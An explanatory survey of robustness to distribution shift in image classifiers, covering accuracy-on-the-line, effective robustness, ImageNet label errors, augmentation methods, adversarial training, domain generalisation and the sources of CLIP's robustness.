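The straight-line relation that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNetV2 is common. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found a similarly close relation for ObjectNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from modern networks to much older methods such as finding the most similar training image, and tested them on tiny photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, among others. On several of these tests, ordinary accuracy accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted images. Training for longer or on more images of the same kind moved a model along the same line.

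Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each photograph has a difficulty τ and each network a skill s. The chance that the network gets the photograph right is Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

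A second test set has a different μ and σ, but the network's skill s stays the same. Eliminating s from the two formulas gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + v

where u and v depend only on the two test sets. This is a straight line once Φ⁻¹ has stretched the scale near 0% and 100%.

Suppose that networks with 76% ordinary accuracy typically score 63% on a shifted set. On the stretched scale, these are 0.71 and 0.33, a drop of about 0.37. If both sets vary equally in difficulty, u is 1 and every network's score drops by that amount on the stretched scale. A network with 90% ordinary accuracy should then score about 82% on the shifted set. It loses 8 points while the weaker networks lose 13, even though it is no more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

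Recht and colleagues don't claim that this explanation is true. It assumes that one number can describe a network's skill, so that some networks do better than others but the same photographs are hard for all of them. This assumption can fail when networks rely on different features. For example, the rule that distinguished cows from camels by the ground beat the outline rule on ordinary photographs but did far worse when the backgrounds were reversed.

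Miller and colleagues found real cases where accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict accuracy on new ones. They trained networks to detect tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between 50%, the chance level, and 95% at the new one. The relation was also weak for random noise added to tiny photographs, but very strong for fog. For wildlife photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others.

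Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features unrelated to the label, can be enough to cause this reversal. Anyone choosing a model for a new hospital therefore needs some labelled images from that hospital.

### Effective robustness

Where the line does hold, researchers can use it to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori and colleagues define *effective robustness* as accuracy on the shifted images above what the model's ordinary accuracy would predict:

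effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

where β is the line fitted to standard models. If models with 76% ordinary accuracy typically score 63% on the shifted set, one that has 76% ordinary accuracy and scores 70% has an effective robustness of 7 points. A model that scores 63% has none, and one that scores 60% has −3.

A model can be more accurate than another on shifted images even though its accuracy has fallen further. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the original images to 75% on the shifted ones, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second may be the better one to use because it is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it has lost 14 percentage points and the first only 5.

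A method can also increase effective robustness and still make a model worse. Taori and colleagues measured accuracy on the hardest of several nearly identical video frames. On one such test, networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately harmful changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But this training reduced ordinary accuracy so much that ResNet-50s with it scored 8.5 points lower on the hard frames than ResNet-50s without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is how much a method changes accuracy on the shifted data.

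In 2020 hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The best of the exceptions had trained on far more data, but gained only about 1 or 2 points. The quantity of data alone did not explain these gains, because when Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes the large gains that CLIP models later made.

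The Perception Encoder model, which learned from captions as CLIP does, scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 80.2% on ImageNetV2. The line from 2019 predicts 1.11 × 85.4 − 20.2 = 74.6%, so the model's effective robustness is about 5.6 points. Part of this may arise because networks trained on ImageNet lose the advantage they have on its own test photographs when they are tested on any other set, while a model trained on web images never had that advantage.

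Taori and colleagues also found that effective robustness to artificial corruptions, such as those in ImageNet-C, correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced ImageNet-R, objected that artificial tests can predict real performance. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on these. The two findings are compatible, since ImageNetV2's photographs are not especially blurry. Results on an artificial corruption seem to be a reasonable guide to performance on its natural counterpart, but a poor guide to performance on unrelated changes.

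### How the answer format changes a model's score

Unlike a classifier, which has to choose from a fixed list of labels, a vision-language model can write anything. In 2026, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues showed in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* how much such a model's score depends on the way researchers collect its answer. They gave GPT-4o 625 ImageNet photographs, each from a different category. When it chose between the original label and three random wrong ones, it picked the original 99.6% of the time. Its score fell to 90.7% when the wrong options were categories that another model often confused with the right one, and to 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 category names.

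The format can also change which model comes out ahead. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on 31,250 photographs, using ImageNet's original labels. Models sometimes gave a name that was not on the list. For the middle column, a text encoder replaced each such answer with the listed name closest in meaning. For the last column, the models saw no list, and the encoder matched all their answers.

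| Model | From a list | From a list, stray answers matched | Free answer, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |

LLaVA-OneVision was 21 points behind InternVL3.5 when both chose from the list, but almost 3 points ahead when both answered freely. In the list test, LLaVA-OneVision gave a name outside the list for 27% of the photographs. Some of those answers were reasonable descriptions, so the list test partly measured how well the model followed instructions.

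### Faulty labels

Kisel and colleagues also relabelled those 31,250 photographs by hand. About 38% showed objects from more than one ImageNet category, and 4% showed no objects from any of them. Nearly 10% had at least one correct label, but the original label was wrong.

With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 90%. The gap between them shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. The scoring rule counts any answer as correct if a photograph has no valid label, which raises every model's score. Without those photographs, the gap is still only about 8 points.

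The order reversed on the 1,894 photographs whose single correct label differed from the original, with GPT-4o getting 38.3% right and EVA-02 26.8%. This is probably because EVA-02 had learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels, including the mistakes, and repeating those mistakes had counted as correct under the original labels.

The new labels aren't perfect either. The annotators could see what models had predicted for each photograph, which may have influenced them. When they rechecked difficult cases where GPT-4o disagreed with their labels, they adopted its answer, alone or alongside their own, about half the time. The relabelling also left out most wild animals, which are hard for non-experts to tell apart. GPT-4o, the newest closed model in the study, dates from 2024, so these scores don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 classify images.

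### Broader tests of general models

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) covers tasks beyond naming, such as locating objects, outlining them and estimating depth. The researchers broke each task into a chain of questions that a model could answer in text. None of the general models came close to the best specialised ones on any task. They were better at identifying what was in a picture than at judging its geometry, although models that reasoned before answering did better on geometry. As with the list of 1,000 names, some of the shortfall may come from turning a visual task into text. All the models tested, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, now have successors.

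Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *OODBench* from 40,000 pairs, each made up of an object in an image and a category. They report that current vision-language models are notably less accurate on these out-of-distribution examples, even when the categories are common. This fits the evidence from ImageNet-A and ObjectNet that familiar kinds of object can appear in unfamiliar ways. The examples were chosen mostly automatically, with little human checking. This makes a large test practical, but the relabelling of ImageNet gives reason for caution, since a wrong label can cause a correct answer to be counted as an error.

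In April 2026, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* extended the idea behind ImageNet-A to vision-language models, using naturally difficult images to test how well they classify images, outline objects and answer questions. It concludes that researchers still need more general ways to make image encoders robust.

### When a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the highest meaningful score that the remaining differences are of little use for comparing them. The highest meaningful score can be well below 100%. If nearly 10% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that always names the object correctly will score only about 90%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels. EVA-02's 90.1% on the original ImageNet labels is already in this range. ImageNet-A has also lost most of its usefulness for comparing the best models,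 now that one has scored above the rough human estimate of 90%.

Failures in rare conditions can also have too little effect on the average score to be noticed. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows fog, and a model that scores 95% overall gets every foggy one wrong. Getting them all right would raise its score by only 0.1 percentage points. On a test of 10,000 photographs, the standard error at that accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points, so the score could not reliably distinguish this model from one that performs well in fog.

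## Training on altered images

*Data augmentation* means altering training images in ways that keep their labels correct, such as adding fog, so that the model stops depending on the features that are altered. For example, if a program repaints the ground in every photograph of a cow or a camel in a random colour, green ground no longer predicts "cow". To reduce its penalty, the model has to use something else, such as the animal's outline.

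Most image networks train on randomly cropped and mirrored photographs. Each time the training program reuses a photograph, it makes a new version, so the network rarely receives exactly the same pixels twice.

An edit that keeps labels correct for one task can make them wrong for another. Flipping a photo of a dog left to right doesn't affect the label "dog", but flipping a "turn left" sign makes it a "turn right" sign. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) shows a photo of a bird whose species label may no longer be correct after a program changed the bird's colours.

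### AugMix

Applying many edits one after another produces varied pictures, but the result may no longer look like a photograph of anything. AugMix avoids this by blending several lightly edited copies:

1. The program makes three copies of a photograph. It applies one to three randomly chosen edits to each copy, such as turning it slightly, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of brightness levels.
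2. It draws three random weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the copies pixel by pixel.
3. It draws another random number, m, between 0 and 1. The finished image is m times the original plus (1 − m) times the average.
4. It repeats these steps to make another version, and the network predicts a label for the original and for both versions.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the original and 80, 140 and 200 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 122. If m is 0.6, the pixel in the finished image is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 122, or about 109.

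The training penalty also rises when the network's predictions for the three images disagree:

loss = L(p₀, y) + λ × JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

Here L is the ordinary penalty for the original photograph with label y, and p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities for the original and the two versions. The number λ sets how much disagreement matters. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If M is the average of the three predictions, then

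JS = [KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)] / 3

where KL(p, M) is the sum over all labels of p × ln(p / M). Suppose there are only two labels, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.7 and 0.5 for the versions. The average is 0.7 and JS is about 0.068. If all three probabilities were 0.7, JS would be zero. It would also be zero if the network were equally wrong about all three images, so the penalty for disagreement is useful only alongside the ordinary one.

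Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix any edit that matched a corruption in ImageNet-C, including noise, blur and changes in contrast. AugMix still lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. The AugMix network was apparently trained for longer than most of the others in the comparison, which may explain a little of the gain.

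They measured each part's contribution on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square in ten categories. An ordinarily trained network got 26.9% of corrupted versions of these photographs wrong. Random chains of edits reduced the error to 17.0%, blending the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and the penalty for disagreement brought it down to 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from more varied training images.

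### Repainting, DeepAugment and noise

Stylized-ImageNet is the collection of repainted photographs that raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Repainting all of ImageNet by adjusting pixels a little at a time would have taken too long, so Geirhos and colleagues used a faster method. A network turns the photograph and a painting into lists of features. For each feature, the program then calculates

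new value = σ_painting × (old value − μ_photo) / σ_photo + μ_painting

where μ is the feature's average over the picture and σ is its standard deviation. Another network turns the new values back into an image. The layout of the photograph mostly survives, but its textures now come from one of 79,434 paintings.

A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures correctly identified 60.2% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs avoided this loss, reaching 76.7%. The network trained only on repainted pictures outperformed the ordinary one on nearly every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried, but did worse on blur. They suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail, which would teach a network to rely on detail that blur removes. In the AugMix comparison, adding repainted pictures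 to ordinary training lowered the mean corruption error to 73.3%, and combining them with AugMix lowered it to 64.9%.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced ImageNet-R, also developed DeepAugment. It passes each photograph through an image-to-image network while randomly disturbing the network's internal calculations. This produces distortions that nobody would think to write as a rule. DeepAugment improved accuracy on ImageNet-R's cartoons and sculptures and on naturally blurry photographs. It did not help networks trained on North American shopfronts to recognise French ones, presumably because distorting a picture of an American shop doesn't make it look French.

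The simplest approach is to add noise to the training images, but researchers disagreed about how far its benefits extend. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one distortion easily beat people on that distortion but hardly improved on others. They trained a network on eight kinds of altered image, including salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They then tested it on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but the network got only 11% to 14% of the images right, compared with about 6% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on uniform noise. Training on uniform noise and testing on salt-and-pepper noise gave a similar result.

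Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, replied that the noise in those experiments had been far too strong. They took a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs and trained it further with milder noise, carefully tuned in strength, on half of the images. The network then beat nearly all earlier methods on ImageNet-C and also made fewer errors on corruptions other than noise. Both results can be right, since training on very heavy noise may teach a network to undo that particular noise, while milder noise may only make it rely less on the finest detail.

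### Why gains on one corruption may not carry over

Relying less on fine detail makes a network worse at recognizing objects in some altered images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by splitting images into wave patterns, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones only a few pixels wide. Noise and blur mostly affect the fine patterns, relative to what photographs normally contain, while fog and low contrast mostly affect the broad ones. A network that has learned to ignore the fine patterns should do better on noise and blur and worse on fog. When Yin and colleagues added noise made only of the broadest patterns, an ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as one trained on noise.

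Yin and colleagues tried training on broad patterns too, using random noise with the same mix of broad and fine patterns as fog. This lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, possibly because fog also fades the edges of objects, which adding noise does not do. Training on a mixture of many different edits worked better, improving accuracy on nearly every corruption.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that gains are largest on corruptions that resemble the training edits, even when the two have different names. For example, AugMix contains no blur, but it overlays shifted copies of a photograph, which looks much like motion blur. Removing the test corruptions from the training edits therefore doesn't make the test independent of the training.

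To measure resemblance, they calculated how each edit or corruption changes a network's internal features, averaged over many images. Call this average change f. The distance between a set of training edits and a corruption is then

d = the smallest value of |f(edit) − average f(corruption)| over all the edits

Mintun and colleagues trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic edits and measured the smallest distance between the edited training images and each test corruption. They used the smallest distance because a network needs very few relevant examples to handle a corruption. In one experiment, errors on one kind of noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the smallest distance and error was above 0.6.

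They then made ten new corruptions that were as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible, such as sparkles, checkerboards and ripples of light and dark. They set the strength so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would make about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates as percentages, not divided by AlexNet's.

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
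| Stylized-ImageNet with ordinary photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Noise in random patches | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Adding noise to patches of training images improves results on ImageNet-C by 8.8 points, and AugMix improves them by 8.9. On the new corruptions, these improvements shrink to 1.1 and 5.3 points. Five other models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

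Averages also hide large differences between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut errors on one wave pattern by 31 points and on dark sparkles by about 2. Mintun and colleagues compare the edits to a training set and the corruptions to a test set, which would make ImageNet-C a test set with only 15 examples. Anyone who knows which conditions a camera will operate in can train on those directly, as the fine-tuning on LAION-C's distortions showed. For unforeseen conditions, a wide variety of edits is safer but doesn't guarantee robustness.

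### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The change is often too small for people to notice.

Such small changes can be effective because they add up over many pixels. Suppose a simple model calculates its score for "dog" by multiplying each of an image's 150,528 numbers by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adding up the results. Moving every number one brightness level up or down at random typically changes the score by about 0.4, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that every change lowers the score, which then falls by about 150. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows why a network can tolerate random noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern designed to fool it.

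*Adversarial training* trains a network on the worst change within a small range:

minimise the average of [max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δ| ≤ ε]

Here x is an image, y its label, f the network and δ the change. Commonly, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The program can't try every possible change, so it searches for one that gives a high penalty. It calculates whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the penalty, changes them all slightly, and repeats this several times while staying within the allowed range. Then it adjusts the network's weights to lower the penalty on the changed image. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the search tends to make training about ten times slower.

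Adversarial training makes networks much harder to fool with small deliberate changes to an image, but it prepares them poorly for bad weather. In the AugMix experiments, four networks misclassified an average of 29.0% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 27.2% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also raised their error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%. AugMix reduced the error on corrupted images to 12.5% and left the error on clean images at about 5%.

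The results on ImageNet were worse. Hendrycks and colleagues report that adversarial training raised the error on clean photographs from 23.9% to 46.2% and the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 94.0%, nearly as high as AlexNet's.

The effect of adversarial training, like that of noise training, depends on the corruption. Yin and colleagues found that it improved a network's performance on noise and many kinds of blur, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with very low contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Results for the same corruption also vary between studies. One group found that adversarial training helped with JPEG compression and elastic stretching on 100 ImageNet categories, while Rusak and colleagues found a slight loss on both with all 1,000. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) argues that adversarial training can improve robustness to many shifts if researchers tune it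 properly. This is plausible, since the size of the allowed change makes a large difference. But it means that resistance to attack is not enough to show that a network is robust in fog.

Rusak and colleagues found a milder method that works better than searching for the worst change to each image. A second network learns which kind of random noise causes the most errors, and the classifier trains on images with that noise added. In tests by Mintun and colleagues, this reduced the error rate from 58.1% to 48.8% on ImageNet-C and from 57.7% to 53.9% on the new corruptions.

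### Training on several environments

Augmentation requires somebody to think of the right edit. An alternative is to collect photographs from several *environments*, such as different hospitals or countries, and use the differences between them to identify which features are reliable. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) gives the standard notation, in which R_e is the average penalty on images from environment e. Ordinary training minimises the average of R_e over environments.

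*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or *group DRO*, minimises the largest R_e instead. The photographs in which 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand can be divided into four groups by animal and ground. A rule that uses only the ground misclassifies 5% of all the photographs, including every cow on sand. A rule that uses only the outline misclassifies 10% of every group. Ordinary training selects the ground rule because it has the lower overall error, whereas group DRO selects the outline rule because its highest error on any group is 10% rather than 100%.

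Group DRO needs a label for the background as well as for the animal. It protects only against new mixtures of the groups it trained on, so it would cope if most cows were photographed on beaches but might not if they were photographed on snow. A very large network can also memorise its training photographs. Its penalty is then close to zero in every group, so focusing on the worst group helps little unless something limits the memorising.

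*Invariant risk minimisation* looks for features that mean the same thing in every environment. Suppose that 99% of animals in one country stand on their usual ground, compared with 91% in another. If both countries have equally many cows and camels, green ground indicates a 99% chance of a cow in the first country and a 91% chance in the second. A cow's outline indicates a 90% chance in both. The method requires one final layer, which turns features into an answer, to be the best possible choice in all environments at once. Training usually approximates this with

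loss = sum of R_e + λ × sum of (how much R_e would change if that environment adjusted the final layer)²

The link between ground and animal differs between the countries, so a model that relies on the ground incurs the extra penalty, while one that relies on the outline does not. If 95% of animals stood on their usual ground in both countries, the ground would look as reliable as the outline, and the method would not penalize relying on it.

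Early results from these methods were hard to compare because researchers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine methods, including group DRO and invariant risk minimisation. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, it matched or beat the best published results across the datasets.

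Part of the difficulty is choosing each method's settings, such as λ, without seeing the new environment. A researcher who picks the λ that works best on the test images has used information that nobody would have in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers an explanation that is more favourable to the specialised methods. Training with an added penalty, such as the one in invariant risk minimisation, means balancing that penalty against the ordinary training loss. The network may then fit its training images less well, which hurts its performance everywhere. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible while keeping the ordinary training loss at its minimum. Its experiments support the idea that earlier methods gave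 up too much ordinary accuracy.

DomainBed shows that the special objectives added little to what the varied images already provided. The varied environments may still have helped, because ordinary training used the images from all of them too. The result is also consistent with the cow example, in which the new conditions are only a different mixture of known groups.

### Generated images and recent results

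Augmentation is still one of the main ways to improve robustness to corruption, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Newer methods add images from *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. These models can produce a million labelled images, but the textures are often slightly wrong.

In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) repainted many of the generated images in the style of paintings to deal with the faulty textures. They also applied a random simple edit to many of the pictures. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on corrupted images from CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and TinyImageNet (200 categories, 64×64 pixels).

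| Added to ordinary training | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| Generated images | 52.0 | 33.7 |
| Repainting | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| Random edits | 65.9 | 39.4 |
| Repainting and random edits | 70.1 | 44.4 |
| All three | 71.6 | 48.0 |

Adding generated images gained only 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on TinyImageNet when the network was already training with repainting and random edits. Each figure is the best of three runs, so chance could account for some of the smaller gain. Repainting the generated images made them more useful for training, even though it made them less like real photographs by the usual measure, the Fréchet distance.

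With longer training and, on the two CIFAR sets, some extra augmentation, the method correctly classified 93.5% of corrupted images from CIFAR-10, 74.9% from CIFAR-100 and 50.2% from TinyImageNet. The earlier method NoisyMix, which combines AugMix with added noise, scored 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3%. The large lead on TinyImageNet may be partly because the generator was trained on the much larger ImageNet and so could supply information that NoisyMix lacked. Gains were again smaller on the unfamiliar corruptions designed by Mintun and colleagues. Before the longer training, combining all three raised TinyImageNet accuracy by about 25 points on the standard corruptions and 14 on the unfamiliar ones. Repainting made each pass through the training images take about 2.7 times as long.

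Other uses of generated images have helped with other kinds of shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on generated pictures with deliberate shifts in appearance improved its results on ImageNet-R by more than 10%. Generated images have also become standard in adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) found that a classifier improves further if it also learns from the diffusion model's internal features, on ImageNet and the two CIFAR collections. These results concern small deliberate changes to images, so they don't show that the same training helps in fog or snow.

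Starting from a model already trained on many images can improve robustness more than any of these edits. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes that fine-tuning such a model can make it substantially more robust than training from scratch. Siedel and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on TinyImageNet without their augmentation. It correctly classified 54.6% of the corrupted images, more than their best small network had with every technique combined. Adding the augmentation raised this to 62.0% and slightly improved accuracy on clean images.

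## Training on larger and more varied data

Adding fog or paint effects to ImageNet photographs changes how they look, but they still show only ImageNet's subjects. The web has far more images, covering a much wider range of subjects, and many already have captions that make manual labeling unnecessary.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images. The model has one network for pictures and another for captions, and each produces lists of numbers called *vectors*. The program scales each vector to a length of 1. To compare a picture with a caption, it multiplies their vectors number by number and adds up the results. This sum, called the *cosine similarity*, is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

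OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's own account of the model, describes the training task as finding a picture's real caption among 32,768 randomly chosen texts. The usual penalty for picture i is

loss = −ln[ exp(sᵢᵢ / T) / sum over all captions j of exp(sᵢⱼ / T) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j, and T controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. The penalty is low only if the picture is much closer to its own caption than to the rest. A matching penalty covers the reverse task of finding the right picture for each caption, and training adjusts both networks to lower the two together.

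Classifying a new photograph works in the same way, with a caption for each possible label. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, and the photograph's vector was (0.8, 0.6). If the vector for "a photo of a dog" is (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the vector for "a photo of a kettle" is (0.96, −0.28), the similarity is 0.60, so the answer is "dog". With T at 0.1, the formula gives "dog" a probability of about 97%.

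The wording of the captions affects the result, and OpenAI admits that finding good wording can take trial and error. Users often write several captions for each label, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a picture of a dog", and average their vectors.

### The gains of 2021

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, reported that one of the largest CLIP models reached 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labelled photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on those photographs has almost exactly the same accuracy. But on ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons, sculptures and toys, CLIP scored 89.0%, while ResNet-50 had scored 36.1%.

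CLIP scored 70.5% on ImageNetV2, while the line fitted to earlier networks predicts 64.8%. The difference, called effective robustness, was about 5.7 points for CLIP and had rarely exceeded 2 points for earlier networks.

Two models with the same ImageNet score differed by 53 points on cartoons and toys. OpenAI compared ordinary ImageNet networks to a student who passes an exam by studying only past papers. Training on ImageNet may well have inflated the older networks' scores on it, but that can't be the main reason for the 53-point difference.

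### The search for the cause

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used in testing, and the method of matching pairs. Taori and colleagues' experiments with parts of ImageNet had already made the number of images an unlikely cause.

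To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered from Flickr the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. About 94% of these texts contained the name of the photograph's category. The researchers then trained one network on the photographs and texts, as CLIP does, and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both networks fell on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift, well below OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

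The next experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. CLIP models trained on this set have extra robustness, and Fang and colleagues tested whether a network could get it from the pictures alone. They took a network that had learned, without any text, to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. They then used a simple word search to find the 1.7 million pictures whose text named exactly one ImageNet category, and fine-tuned the network on those. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions.

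More than a hundred variations of the test captions, including some padded with random words, raised effective robustness only when they lowered accuracy. Mixing random guesses into a model's predictions has the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on every test set. Networks trained on ImageNet to match altered versions of the same picture also gained little or no effective robustness.

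Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more varied training images. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to assemble such a collection without paid labelling. The evidence against captions as a direct cause is strong because both conditions used the same photographs. However, the models were weak. The main caption-trained ones scored 31% to 38% on ImageNet, and extending the result to a model that scores 76% assumes that the lines stay straight. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question.

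The evidence that *variety* improves robustness is weaker. The experiments compared whole collections, which differ in many ways, and didn't measure how varied each one was. Other researchers had found that a model trained on a mixture of two sources usually has an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. If variety were all that mattered, the mixture should often beat both. The gains might also come from web collections containing pictures like those in the tests.

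### Whether CLIP had already seen the test conditions

The web contains many sketches, so a sketch of a dog may not be out-of-distribution for CLIP. OpenAI reported early on that CLIP did poorly on images its training data did not cover, such as handwritten digits. CLIP read only 88% of a standard set of these digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched the web collection LAION for close matches to the test pictures. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model correctly named up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, but 35% of those with no close match.

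Sketches with many lookalikes in the training data may just show common, easy objects, so the researchers removed the lookalikes and trained again. They started with about 200 million LAION pictures and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet photograph, then deleted every LAION picture that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million pictures, about 4%, and left a collection no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet is.

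Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ordinary accuracy, would be expected to score about 14%. The same procedure lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.9% to 69.5% and made almost no difference on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Lookalikes helped with sketches, but they explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

Deleting the sketches most like a test sketch of a dog still leaves millions of other drawings from which a model can learn how lines represent things. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the 2023 deletions were *renditions*, such as drawings, paintings and graphics. For the new study, they tried to remove all renditions.

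They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous. A picture with fine, realistic texture counted as a photograph and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition. They trained classifiers on most of these and kept only pictures classified with high confidence, so that about 98% of each set should be correctly labelled. This gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, since ImageNet-R, for example, contains some ordinary photographs.

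They then trained CLIP models of the same design on different sets of 57 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the cleaned tests.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The second row gives the best evidence that the lack of renditions caused this loss, because replacing 13 million photographs with renditions was enough to recover it. The random sample is weaker evidence because it also contains collages and other ambiguous pictures, so it differs from the photographs in several ways. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call CLIP's ability to generalise to new styles an illusion.

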